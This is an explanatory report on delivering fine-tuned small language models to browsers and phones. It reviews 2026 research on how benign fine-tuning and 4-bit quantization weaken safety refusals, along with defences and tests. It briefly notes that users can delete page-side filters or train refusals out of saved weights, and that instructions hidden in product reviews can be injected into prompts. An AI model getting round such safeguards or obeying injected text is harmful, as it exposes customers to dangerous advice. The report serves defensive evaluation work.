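# Shipping Fine-Tuned Language Models to Browsers and Devices: Safety, Model Extraction and Responsibility

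## How a fine-tuned model is delivered to a browser or phone

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The results of its training are stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who has the weights file can run, copy and change the model. Most people use language models through a server. Their question is sent to a company's data centre, where the model runs, and only the answer comes back.

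Small models can instead run on the user's own laptop or phone, sometimes inside the browser, which is called on-device inference. Song, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Resident Speculative Decoding for In-Browser LLM Inference with WebGPU*, point out that the user's text stays on the device, the site pays nothing per token, and the assistant keeps working offline. But the developer has to give the user the model's weights.

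Suppose a retailer of cleaning products wants an assistant in its web shop that can tell customers which descaler suits a coffee machine or whether a bathroom spray will mark marble. The retailer takes an open model with two billion weights and fine-tunes it on product sheets and old customer correspondence. Its web page then loads the fine-tuned model, which runs in each visitor's browser. The organisation that trained and released the original model is the base-model maker. The retailer is the shipping developer because it changed the model and delivered it to the public.

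### From base model to compressed file

The retailer first chooses a base model, a general model with public weights. For a web page, file size rules out most candidates. *Llamas on the Web* (Levine, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models small enough to run in browsers. Their compressed files ranged from 0.23 GB, for a model with 350 million weights, to 3.11 GB, for Google's Gemma 4 E2B.

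Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, usually pairs of a question and the answer the developer wants. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* suggests 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and 5,000 or more for a complex one. Microsoft's *LoRA Fine-Tuning for Phi Silica* calls for at least a few thousand and gives an average training time of 45 to 60 minutes on a rented data-centre GPU.

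Both companies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A model keeps its weights in large tables, or matrices. For each matrix W that the developer wants to adjust, training produces two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then computes with

W' = W + (α/r)BA

Here r, the rank, is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a constant that scales the addition. If W is 2048 by 2048, it holds about 4.2 million weights. At rank 16, B is 2048 by 16 and A is 16 by 2048, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, one sixty-fourth as many. The product BA is the same size as W and can change every entry in it, but each row of BA must be a combination of the 16 rows of A.

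The B and A matrices for the whole model make up the LoRA adapter. The developer can keep the adapter in a separate file and apply it when the model loads, which lets several apps share one base model, each with its own adapter. The developer can instead merge the adapter into the model by doing the addition once and saving W' in place of W. This produces an ordinary model file the size of the original and adds no arithmetic at run time. A retailer that sends visitors a complete model anyway has little reason to keep the adapter separate.

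The merged model is still too big. At 16 bits per weight, two billion weights take 2,000,000,000 × 16 ÷ 8 bytes, or 4 GB. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. In llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running models on ordinary computers, most formats follow a rule that Levine and colleagues write as

q = round((x − μ)/s),  x̂ = s·q + μ

where x is the original weight, q the small whole number that goes into the file, s a scale, μ an optional offset, and x̂ the approximate weight that the device recovers when it runs the model. The software works through the weights in blocks, often of 32, and picks a scale for each block from the range of values in it. If the largest weight in a block is 0.14 and q may run from −7 to 7, then s is 0.02 (with no offset), and a weight of 0.053 goes into the file as 3 and comes out as 0.06.

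The scales also take up space. Song and colleagues use 4 bits per weight plus one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights, or 4 + 16/32 = 4.5 bits per weight. This shrinks the retailer's model from 4 GB to 1.125 GB. Real files differ somewhat. Levine and colleagues list Qwen3.5-2B at 1.28 GB in a common llama.cpp format that stores some layers at higher precision than others. Each such file is a separate build of the model, made with one method for one runtime. The rounding can change which requests a build refuses, as well as its size.

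### Into the browser

A runtime is the software that loads the weights and does the arithmetic, and each runtime requires its own packaging. WebLLM needs converted weights and a compiled library of code for that model, both of which the developer prepares in advance and hosts online (Ruan, Qin and colleagues, *WebLLM*, 2024). Transformers.js, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, reads files in the ONNX format. LlamaWeb, which Levine and colleagues built in 2026 as a browser version of llama.cpp, reads llama.cpp's GGUF format.

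The retailer then puts the files on its own server or in a public repository, and the page downloads them much as it would a picture. On a connection of 50 megabits per second, 1.1 GB takes about three minutes. The page keeps the file on disk so that the visitor doesn't have to download it again. LlamaWeb can use the Origin Private File System for this, a storage area that the browser reserves for one site. Other sites cannot read the files stored there, but the owner of the computer can.

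A browser runs the model using WebGPU and WebAssembly. WebGPU lets a page run computations on the graphics chip, regardless of manufacturer. WebAssembly is a compact low-level code that runs on the main processor at near-native speed, and WebLLM uses it for supporting work such as making the output follow a required format. To generate a reply, the model first processes the whole prompt, which is called prefill, and then produces the reply one token at a time, which is called decoding.

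Models run more slowly in a browser than in a program installed on the same machine. On a MacBook, Ruan and colleagues measured WebLLM at 71% and 80% of native decoding speed for two models. Levine and colleagues found a wider gap on an NVIDIA RTX 5080, where native code decoded up to 2.5 times faster than their browser backend and processed prompts up to ten times faster. Part of the slowdown comes from security checks, because WebGPU validates every operation that a page sends to the graphics chip. Maczan (2026), in *Characterizing WebGPU Dispatch Overhead for LLM Inference Across Four GPU Vendors*, put the overhead at 24 to 71 microseconds per operation in most set-ups and at about 1,040 in Firefox. Even a model with half a billion weights needs hundreds of operations per token, so at a millisecond each, a single token could take most of a second. This is consistent with Levine and colleagues'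 results on an Apple M3 laptop, where the same model produced about 52 tokens per second in Chrome and about one in Firefox.

Phones run out of memory before speed becomes a problem. Safari on iOS allows a tab less than 500 MB. Levine and colleagues tested ten models, and the weakest devices, iPhones and low-power Android hardware, could fit only the four smallest, which were no larger than 0.4 GB. A Samsung Galaxy S24 ran all ten. The retailer's 1.1 GB build will therefore not load in an iPhone's browser, so those customers will need a smaller model or a server, or will have to go without the helper.

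The three runtimes differ a good deal. The table's first four rows come from Levine and colleagues, and the last three come from Song and colleagues, who tested the runtimes on three graphics chips in October 2026. Both teams used Llama 3.2 1B for the memory and speed figures.

| | WebLLM | Transformers.js | LlamaWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible models on Hugging Face, May 2026 | 400 | 41,632 | 177,691 |
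| Weight formats | 6 | 7 | 23 |
| Peak memory against LlamaWeb | +49% | +41% | baseline |
| Decoding speed against LlamaWeb | −35% | −41% | baseline |
| Milliseconds per token, laptop GPU | 24.5 | 31.1 | 22.9 |
| Milliseconds per token, integrated GPU | 107.7 | 64.9 | 41.2 |
| Milliseconds per token, workstation GPU | 8.9 | 9.0 | 11.5 |

Levine and colleagues were measuring their own software, with uncompressed 16-bit weights. Song and colleagues were promoting a rival runtime and used all three engines as baselines, with the 4-bit weights that a retailer would send. In their test, LlamaWeb was the fastest of the three on the two weaker chips and the slowest on the workstation. On the integrated GPU, WebLLM completed only 64 of 220 prompts with this model, and it failed mostly on the longest prompts. Levine and colleagues measured LlamaWeb's prefill at 49% of WebLLM's speed and 79% of Transformers.js's,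 which is a drawback if the page includes a whole product sheet in every prompt.

Because the retailer will convert its own model, the number of compatible models matters less to it than whether the runtime supports the base model's architecture and works on the range of computers its customers own.

### Three routes to the device

A web page can supply any model, with any fine-tuning, that fits on the visitor's hardware. The developer can also use a model already provided by the browser or operating system, but by late 2026 developers could do only limited fine-tuning of those models.

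Chrome supplies Gemini Nano, Google's small model, and web pages can send it prompts through the Prompt API, an interface that Google (2026) described as stable in Chrome 148. *Intent to Ship*, the announcement on Chromium's developer list, blink-dev, gives saved bandwidth as one reason to prefer the built-in model over a custom one, because many sites can share a single download. Kerns (2026) reported in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* that the model takes up about 4 GB once installed and requires roughly 20 GB of free disk space. Google's guide *The Prompt API* (2025), as revised in May 2026, also requires either more than 4 GB of graphics memory, or 16 GB of ordinary memory and four processor cores, and it excludes phones.

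A developer can use this interface to set instructions, example exchanges, expected languages and a schema for the output. The guide documents no way to supply weights. Chrome does download LoRA adapters, but Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025) describes them only as parts of Chrome's own features, such as its proofreader. It also says that Chrome picks a larger or smaller variant of Gemini Nano to suit the machine, replaces it when a new version comes out, and may delete it when the disk fills up, even in the middle of a session. A page's code cannot check which version is running. Other browsers may supply other models, and an engineer on Chrome's built-in AI team grants on the blog domenic.me that a site tuned to Gemini Nano might break on Phi-4-mini, the model in Microsoft's Edge. This concern has contributed to a long dispute about the interface. The retailer could use the interface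 to give its helper careful instructions, but it would be testing them against a model that Google can replace at any time.

Web Models API's *Models belong in every browser*, a proposal from September 2026, would let a page name a specific open-weight model by an identifier tied to fixed weights. The browser would run that model or report that it could not, and sites could share the download. Whether a small retailer could get its own fine-tuned model listed depends on who would keep the catalogue of identifiers, which is still an open question.

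For a while, native apps had a better option. On version 26 of Apple's operating systems, an app can load the developer's own adapter, about 160 MB in size, onto the system's language model. Each adapter works with only one version of that model, so developers had to retrain whenever Apple changed it. Apple has since discontinued this option. According to its toolkit page, release 26.0.0 of the toolkit is the last and is incompatible with version 27 and later. When a developer asked about a successor in Apple's *Adapter Training Toolkit* forum thread in June 2026, the reply was "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27".

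Google also discourages Android developers from using adapters. The Android Developers Blog (2026) explained in January that Android keeps one system model for all apps to save memory, which makes it difficult to give each app its own adapter. It recommended a tool that automatically searches for better prompts instead. Windows is the exception, because as of April 2026 an app could load a developer's adapter from disk onto Phi Silica, the language model built into Microsoft's Copilot+ PCs. Microsoft labels the interface for loading adapters experimental and requires special authorization for some Phi Silica functions.

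A native app can carry a complete model and a runtime such as llama.cpp, as the web page does. Outside Windows, developers who want their own fine-tuning on the user's device have to ship the whole model. They then have no platform owner to update or remove it.

### What leaves with the file

If the retailer had kept its model on a server, it would hold the only copy of the fine-tuned weights, and customers could study only the model's answers. Once the page sends the weights to the browser, any visitor can save them, along with any traces of the training examples they contain. Microsoft warns that a poorly fine-tuned model may repeat its training data word for word, and the retailer's data includes letters from customers.

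On a server, the operator can also screen each question before the model receives it and each answer before it is sent, and the user can't bypass these filters. On the device, the filter is part of the page's code, and a visitor who knows how to open the browser's developer tools can delete the line that calls it. The filter still protects visitors who don't change the code, who are presumably the vast majority.

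A server can record every exchange, whereas a local model need not send anything back. That privacy is a reason to run the model locally, but it can leave the developer without logs. If a customer complains in March about advice she got in January, the retailer may have no record of the conversation and may not know which build she was running. The page could send transcripts to the retailer, but users would lose much of their privacy, and the retailer would still get nothing from a visitor who is offline or blocks the request. Microsoft tells developers who fine-tune Phi Silica to monitor and audit the model's outputs, but a developer can only partly follow that advice when the model runs on someone else's computer.

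Mistakes take longer to fix when the model runs on the user's device than when it runs on a server. A server operator who finds a dangerous answer can change the model or its instructions, and every customer's next reply reflects the change. The retailer's page can check for a new build at each visit and download another 1.1 GB, but a tab that is already open keeps using the old one. The retailer has even less control over withdrawing the model. A server operator can close an abusive account or shut down the service. The retailer can remove the file from its host, which stops new downloads but doesn't affect copies people have already saved.

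How much any of this matters depends on the user's role. Often the user is the person harmed. For example, a customer asks whether she can use an acidic descaler after a bleach spray, the model's answer is yes, and she breathes in chlorine gas. A filter in the page would have protected her as well as one on a server, because she had no wish to remove it. In this case, the missing log and the slow correction count against the retailer, especially if other customers are getting the same advice.

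The situation is different when the user himself alters or misuses the model. He might save the weights and train the refusals out of them, or edit the page until the helper produces abuse and then post a screenshot under the retailer's name. The retailer cannot stop him with filters on the page, and it has no account to close. But the base model was already public, and for many purposes he could have started from that instead, so the retailer contributes to any harm only through what its version gave him beyond the original.

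An outsider may also attack the user or the model. Someone who breaks into the retailer's file host could replace the build with one that recommends dangerous mixtures, and someone else could hide instructions in a product review that the page feeds into the prompt. The customer and the retailer are both victims of such attacks, and keeping the weights secret would not protect either of them. Checking the file before the browser runs it might catch the replaced build, but not the hidden instructions in the review.

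## How fine-tuning changes a small model's refusals

The retailer's base model comes with safety training. Its maker trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewarded safe replies over unsafe ones, until the model answered a request for instructions on making poison gas with something like "I can't help with that." Fine-tuning often removes many of these refusals, even when the training data contains nothing harmful, as with the retailer's product sheets and customer letters.

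In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's safety training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on public datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, which pair everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, based on the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each reply for harm from 1 to 5. Both models became more harmful, though less so than after training on harmful examples. Qi and colleagues worried that a developer building a chatbot for high-school students might trust the base model's safety training and not notice that fine-tuning had weakened it.

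### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the answers in the training set become more probable. For questions q and wanted answers a, it minimises

L = −Σ log p(a | q)

where p(a | q) is the probability that the model gives to the answer. Each of the retailer's examples pairs a question with a helpful reply, so training pushes the model towards answering thousands of times and never towards declining. Harmful requests don't appear in the sum. If a change to the weights also makes the model answer those requests, L is no worse for it.

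Refusals are easy to disturb because they depend heavily on how the reply begins. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training and then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. The share of harmful requests that got an unsafe reply rose from zero to 59.6%. When they made every reply start with an apology, the share fell to 2.1% without any change to the weights.

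Qi and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why fine-tuning weakens refusals. The model might forget its safety training, or training for helpfulness might outweigh it. A refusal rate can't distinguish the two, because a model that no longer recognises a harmful request gets the same score as one that recognises it but answers anyway.

To tell the two apart, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, examined the models' hidden states. A model converts each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and a linear probe is a classifier based on a weighted sum of those numbers. The team trained probes on eight chat models to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the probes unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions of those models. They took readings at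 the last token of the user's request and at the last formatting token before the reply begins.

At the end of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well in all 138 versions as in the original models, even in one version that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. The separation was weaker just before the reply, where Cao and colleagues measured it as the distance between the two groups' average scores, divided by the spread of the scores. In the 84 versions whose compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points, a median of 38% of the original separation remained, compared with 87% in the other versions. The harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side. For example, after Llama 3.1 8B was trained on Alpaca, a request for help with robbing a bank moved about halfway there, and the model answered it. After training on GSM8K,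 a set of school maths problems, the request did not move and the model still refused it.

So the fine-tuned models still represented the requests as harmful but refused fewer of them. This is evidence against the models having forgotten the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives separate evidence that recognising harm and producing harmful text are separable inside a model. However, a probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not be using it. The probes also did less well on requests from sources they had not been trained on, where the weakened models kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request.

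It is less clear which layers the damage is in. Guo and colleagues place it in the last layers, partly because copying the final layer's hidden state from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But the model chooses its first token almost directly from that state, so copying it was bound to restore most of the behaviour, wherever the damage began. Cao and colleagues found that the change was already visible halfway through the layers in five of the eight models they tested.

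### What the 2026 measurements found

In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B with LoRA and reported results for 12 datasets. Before fine-tuning, the models gave harmful replies to between 1% and 5% of harmful prompts, depending on the model and the test. Afterwards, the average rates were between 19% and 31%.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) report less alarming results in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four models, with between one and eight billion weights, for five epochs (passes through the data) and tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts after each epoch. The rate of harmful responses generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell. By the end, only Llama 3.2 1B had a higher average rate than at the start. Its rate was 9.4% before fine-tuning and between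 10.7% and 17.1% in the versions that did best on their tasks.

Four of the 2026 teams tested a Llama model with eight billion weights (Llama 3 for Aliev and colleagues, Llama 3.1 for the others), so their LoRA results can be compared.

| | Guo and colleagues | Cao and colleagues | Aliev and colleagues | Vishnubhotla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5,000 Alpaca examples | 1,600 examples from each of five datasets | 12 datasets | Four tasks with checkable answers |
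| Epochs | 5 | At most 1 | 3 | Up to 5 |
| Judge | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3.8-27B | beaver-dam-7b | Llama Guard 3 8B |
| Harmful rate before | 6.2% | 0.7% | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Harmful rate after | 44.8% | 34–59% for general instructions and code; 0.3–1.4% for maths and medical questions | 22.4% on average | 3.6–7.8% |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the training data. Cao and colleagues found that training on broad collections of instructions usually weakened refusals, while training on narrow tasks mostly did not. The average from Aliev and colleagues combines both kinds. Their Llama model gave harmful replies to 85.6% of the prompts in AdvBench, a common test set, after training on the general instruction set OpenHermes, but to only 0.8% after training on news classification. The retailer's letters are closer to the instruction sets than to the narrow tasks because they contain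 free-form questions and helpful answers.

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can still weaken refusals. Cao and colleagues found that training on GSM8K raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on the same maths problems substantially reduced refusals in Gemma-2-2B, which is about the size of the retailer's model, and in Llama 3.1 8B, where Cao and colleagues found no reduction.

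Longer training doesn't reliably restore refusals. Cao and colleagues stopped within the first epoch, when Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw harm rising, so more training might have brought some refusals back. But Guo and colleagues trained for five epochs and still measured a harmful rate of 44.8%. The number of examples mattered more in their tests. With 100 examples, LoRA left Llama's harmful rate at 2.4%, while full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, raised it to 75.4%. With 5,000 examples, LoRA's advantage was much smaller, though it still held Qwen2.5 7B's rate to 9.1%. A retailer that follows Apple's suggestion of 5,000 or more examples for a complex task can't count on LoRA alone to preserve refusals.

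The teams also counted different things as harm. Cao and colleagues counted compliance, meaning the model did what the user asked. Llama Guard, the judge in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' main results, flags unsafe content, so a reply that engages with a dangerous question but gives only safe information can pass. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both standards to models trained on Alpaca, compliance was generally higher. For the 1B Llama, unsafe content fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose. Results also depended on the prompts. After GSM8K training, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

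Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter sometimes replied to harmful requests the same way, and Llama Guard marked many of these harmless replies as unsafe. This makes it hard to trust the reported rise in Qwen3 4B's harmful rate from 27.0% to 48.7% after training on ARC, a set of school science questions. Aliev and colleagues' ARC results are also inconsistent. Their main results give the fine-tuned Llama a harmful rate of 41.7%, but a later comparison gives 8.6% for the same base model and dataset.

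The results also vary by chance. When Cao and colleagues repeated each training run with three random seeds, results for the same model and dataset differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Most of these tests used models with seven billion weights or more, so there is little evidence on models small enough for a browser. The 1B Llama and Gemma-2-2B are the closest to the retailer's case, and both refused fewer requests after fine-tuning.

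All of this concerns accidental loss. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove a model's safety training deliberately.

### Keeping or restoring refusals

The easiest place to intervene is the training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, found that training on harmless data gradually moves the weights in an unsafe direction, and they score each example by how much it contributes to that movement. Scoring requires a gradient for every example and some extra reference models, which is a lot of work for a small team. The benefit may also be modest. Guo and colleagues used an earlier method to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety training, and full fine-tuning on them still gave a harmful rate of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples.

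A simpler check is to put the training questions to the base model and see which ones it refuses. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) showed that training a model to answer harmless questions it initially refuses can make it refuse less in general. A retailer of cleaning products may well have such questions in its training data, such as which chemicals kill black mould. Dropping them would defeat part of the purpose of fine-tuning, but the retailer could keep them and add some examples of refusing harmful requests.

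A few safety examples may be enough to repair the model. Guo and colleagues found that 10 safety examples, added after training on 100 harmless ones, brought the harmful rate back to zero, and that 50 were enough after 5,000. Most scores on general tests barely moved, although one reading-comprehension score fell by 10.6 points. Aliev and colleagues got worse results with a related method that uses a single safety example. It cut their Llama model's harmful rate on one test from 22.4% to 0.7%, but average accuracy on the tasks the model had just learned fell from 69.3% to 54.0%. This kind of repair takes little computing and adds nothing to the download, so the retailer can reasonably try it, provided it tests the product answers again afterwards.

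SaLoRA changes the LoRA training itself. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, first run about 300 harmful prompts with safe replies through the original model and record the output of each weight matrix W. They find the 32 directions in which those outputs are strongest and store them as the columns of a matrix U. The projection is then

C = I − UUᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. Multiplying by C removes whatever part of a vector lies along the stored directions. In two dimensions, if the stored direction is (1, 0) and the adapter would add (0.3, 0.5) to a layer's output, C reduces the addition to (0, 0.5). The finished matrix is

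W' = W + C(BA − B₀A₀)

where B₀ and A₀ are the adapter's starting values. The adapter can still learn the task, but at each matrix it can't add anything along the directions most active when the original model handled harmful requests.

Fine-tuning Llama-2-chat-7B on Alpaca with ordinary LoRA at rank 16 raised its rate of harmful responses from zero to 23.7%, compared with 3.5% for SaLoRA. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 1.4% to 11.7% with LoRA and to 2.9% with SaLoRA. In a separate test on commonsense questions, SaLoRA's average accuracy was slightly higher than LoRA's. The safety results may overstate SaLoRA's benefit, because the prompts used to build its projection and those used to test it both came from AdvBench.

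These results all come from training on harmless data. Harmful examples mixed into the data could probably get past the projection, because it blocks only 32 directions, leaving training free to use the other 2,016 in a layer with 2,048 output dimensions. A retailer that buys training data or collects it from the public should therefore screen it first. The gains may also differ on another base model. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared attacks and defences under the same conditions and found that how well a defence works depends on the model's architecture and safety training.

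SaLoRA suits a browser well. Preparation took 0.12 hours on a data-centre GPU, compared with about three hours for training. A separate adapter file takes twice the usual space because it must also hold the starting values, but merging everything into W' avoids the extra space.

Other methods repair a LoRA adapter after training. *CSULoRA* (2026) lists several that project, prune or merge the adapter's weights, and adds one that weakens the risky parts of an update instead of deleting them. These methods also add nothing to run on the device, but they can reduce accuracy. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which estimates a safe direction from the difference between a chat model and its version before safety training. On science questions, the safest SafeLoRA version of the 1B Llama gave fewer harmful replies (6.0%, down from 10.8%), but its accuracy fell from 55.4% to 46.3%. With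 Qwen3 8B on the same questions, both safety and accuracy got worse.

HyperSafe leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and adds a small side network that reads the model's hidden states as it processes a prompt. The side network gives the prompt a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the model answers as usual. To avoid training a new side network for every fine-tuned model, Aliev and colleagues built a hypernetwork, a second network with about 230 million weights, that generates one from the model's hidden states on 50 sample prompts. This takes less than a minute on a GPU. Harmful response rates fell below 1% on all 12 datasets. Task accuracy fell by less than a point on average, but the Llama model trained on Dolly, whose general questions are among the closest to the retailer's, lost 3.4 points.

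The side network would be small enough to download. It has 3–4% as many weights as the main model, so if that ratio held for a model with two billion weights, it would add roughly 34 to 45 MB at 4.5 bits per weight. Running it is harder, because the browser runtime would have to pass it hidden states from many layers, which probably requires a custom build. Aliev and colleagues tested only models with seven or eight billion weights. Their hypernetwork also works only for the base model it was trained on, and training it took 18 fine-tuned models, each with its own side network. A retailer with a single model would do better to train one side network directly. A user can also delete the side network, like any other filter in the page.

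For most small developers, the sensible order is to clean the data, add some refusals to it, and then use SaLoRA if the refusal rate still falls. HyperSafe would be worth the engineering effort only if these steps failed.

### What to measure before release

The retailer should test the model before and after fine-tuning, with the same prompts, instructions and sampling settings. Without the first test, it can't tell what its own training changed. It should also test the compressed build, because quantization can change refusals again.

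The harmful prompts should include a public set and some that fit the shop, such as requests for ways to hurt someone with cleaning products. Small differences in the measured rate mean little, because with 330 prompts a rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way, and another training run might give a different result. If the retailer has several fine-tuned versions of one base model, a probe like the one Cao and colleagues used can rank them by how much refusal they have lost without generating any replies, but it can't give the actual rate of compliance.

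Refusals of harmless requests need a separate test, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful prompts. The public test set XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. The retailer should add questions its customers ask, like how to kill mould or what dissolves hair in a drain. An unnecessary refusal can be dangerous, for example when a customer asks which products she must not mix.

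An automatic judge can label all these replies, but someone should read a sample, including every reply that two judges label differently. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend measuring perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns the text a low probability. A jump in perplexity suggests that the replies have become incoherent and that the judge's labels may be unreliable.

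None of these tests covers a customer who asks in good faith whether she can use an acidic descaler after a bleach spray. She should get a clear warning, but a model with a perfect refusal rate can still answer yes. For questions like hers, the retailer needs a list of correct answers written by someone who knows the products, and should check both models against it.

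## How compression changes the model that is shipped

The retailer has so far tested its fine-tuned model at 16 bits per weight, but customers will download a 4-bit build in which almost every weight is slightly different. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, observes that people usually check only whether such a build is still capable and assume that its refusals haven't changed.

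### How the methods round

Plain rounding with one scale per group of weights is called round-to-nearest. In a group of four weights, 0.14, 0.053, −0.031 and 0.008, the largest again sets the scale at 0.02. The file stores 7, 3, −2 and 0, and the device recovers 0.14, 0.06, −0.04 and 0, with rounding errors of 0, +0.007, −0.009 and −0.008.

If the first weight were 0.42, the scale would rise to 0.06, and −0.031 would be rounded to −0.06, almost twice its true size. One large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. Smaller groups limit this effect to fewer weights but need more scales. With a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for each group, groups of 64 take 4.5 bits per weight and groups of 32 take 5.

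AWQ and GPTQ also store 4-bit whole numbers, but they first run sample text through the model to find out which errors matter most. AWQ enlarges the weights that multiply the most important inputs before it rounds them. If it doubles −0.031 to −0.062, the result rounds to −0.06. The model then halves the matching input, which makes the effective weight −0.03 and cuts the error from 0.009 to 0.001.

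GPTQ rounds weights one at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. Suppose the weights 0.053 and 0.031 multiply two inputs that are nearly always equal, so that only their sum, 0.084, matters. Rounding each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.02 gives 0.06 and 0.04, which add up to 0.10. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.06, subtracts the extra 0.007 from the second, and rounds the resulting 0.024 to 0.02, for a sum of 0.08. Both methods are designed to keep the model's output on the sample text close to the original, but neither is designed to preserve refusals unless that text includes harmful requests.

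GGUF files can hold weights at many precisions. A common choice is Q4_K_M, which mixes precisions and averages nearly 5 bits per weight.

### When quality holds and refusals fall

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether a developer can skip the safety tests if a compressed model still writes well. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights in GGUF formats from 16 bits down to about 2.5, plus five AWQ and six GPTQ builds. Kadadekar tested each one on ordinary tasks, such as summarising and writing code, and on a set of safety prompts. One quality measure was BERTScore, which estimates how close a reply is in meaning to a reference answer.

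Kadadekar labelled a combination "hidden-danger" if its refusal rate fell by at least 10 percentage points but its quality did not fall by more than 2. Nine combinations met this definition, with refusal rates down by 12 to 68 points, and seven of them were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. The worst was a GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, which would have passed a check of quality alone because its BERTScore rose by 8.5 points, even though its refusal rate dropped from 93.6% to 25.5%.

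Gemma 3 12B labelled the safety answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 of them. The two models agreed on 89.9%, and all nine combinations stayed in the hidden-danger group under Claude's labels. However, Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), a project report on the same data, shows that the drops of 12 to 68 points come from a keyword detector. By Gemma's labels, the drop for the worst build was 44 points instead of 68. In a GPTQ build of Phi-2, the detector found refusals in 3.2% of replies and Gemma found them in 41.9%, because the compressed model often refused in words not on the keyword list.

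A 44-point drop would still be a serious loss, but rounding may not be the only cause. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files, including the uncompressed baselines, in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in two others. If those programs format prompts differently, some of the measured drop could come from the formatting rather than from quantization. The rise in quality is suspicious for the same reason, since rounding rarely improves a model by eight points. Banterhearts attributes the rise to the model writing fluent harmful replies instead of short refusals, but the quality scores came from ordinary tasks rather than harmful requests.

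### Whether the particular rounding error matters

A 4-bit build might refuse differently because of its particular pattern of rounding errors, or because any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Kaya designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations, using Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B. Each model answered the same prompts at 16, 8 and 4 bits, in the same software. The 8-bit builds served as a control because their predictions on ordinary text were almost identical to the originals'. Kaya recorded the main tests before collecting the data, but in a private repository rather than a public registry.

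In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. The 8-bit builds worded most of their replies differently from the originals, and the judge's label changed for between 3% and 10% of prompts. Yet the rate of harmful replies changed by no more than 1.2 points, which is within chance. The models always chose the most probable next token, so when complying and refusing are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the weights can change an early token and, with it, the rest of the reply. These changes can go in either direction. In Llama's 4-bit build, 104 of the 562 labels changed, 52 towards harm and 52 away from it, so the rate of harmful replies stayed the same.

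Two 4-bit builds, including Llama's, did behave differently from the original models. On 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals, the original Llama complied with 45.0% and the 4-bit build with 34.8%. The 8-bit build showed no clear change. The 4-bit build also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, up from 9.5%), so it was not better at recognising harm.

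Qwen2.5-3B shifted the other way, but only when Kaya supplied the compliant opening. The judge found harmful content in 18.0% of the original's replies and 24.2% of the 4-bit build's. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies from the three models by hand, without knowing which build had written which, and estimated from these labels that Qwen2.5-3B's rise was 19.4 points (margin of error 6 to 33). Much of the gap between the two results comes from replies that reached the length limit just as they began to comply, because the judge tended to rate them harmless. Qwen3-4B showed no reliable shift in either test.

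Kaya then made altered copies of the 16-bit models by adding errors of the same overall size as the real compression errors. In the group of four weights above, the real errors were 0, +0.007, −0.009 and −0.008. A mirror build would reverse their signs, adding 0, −0.007, +0.009 and +0.008. A shuffled build would add the same four errors to different weights, and a noise build would replace them with random numbers of matching size.

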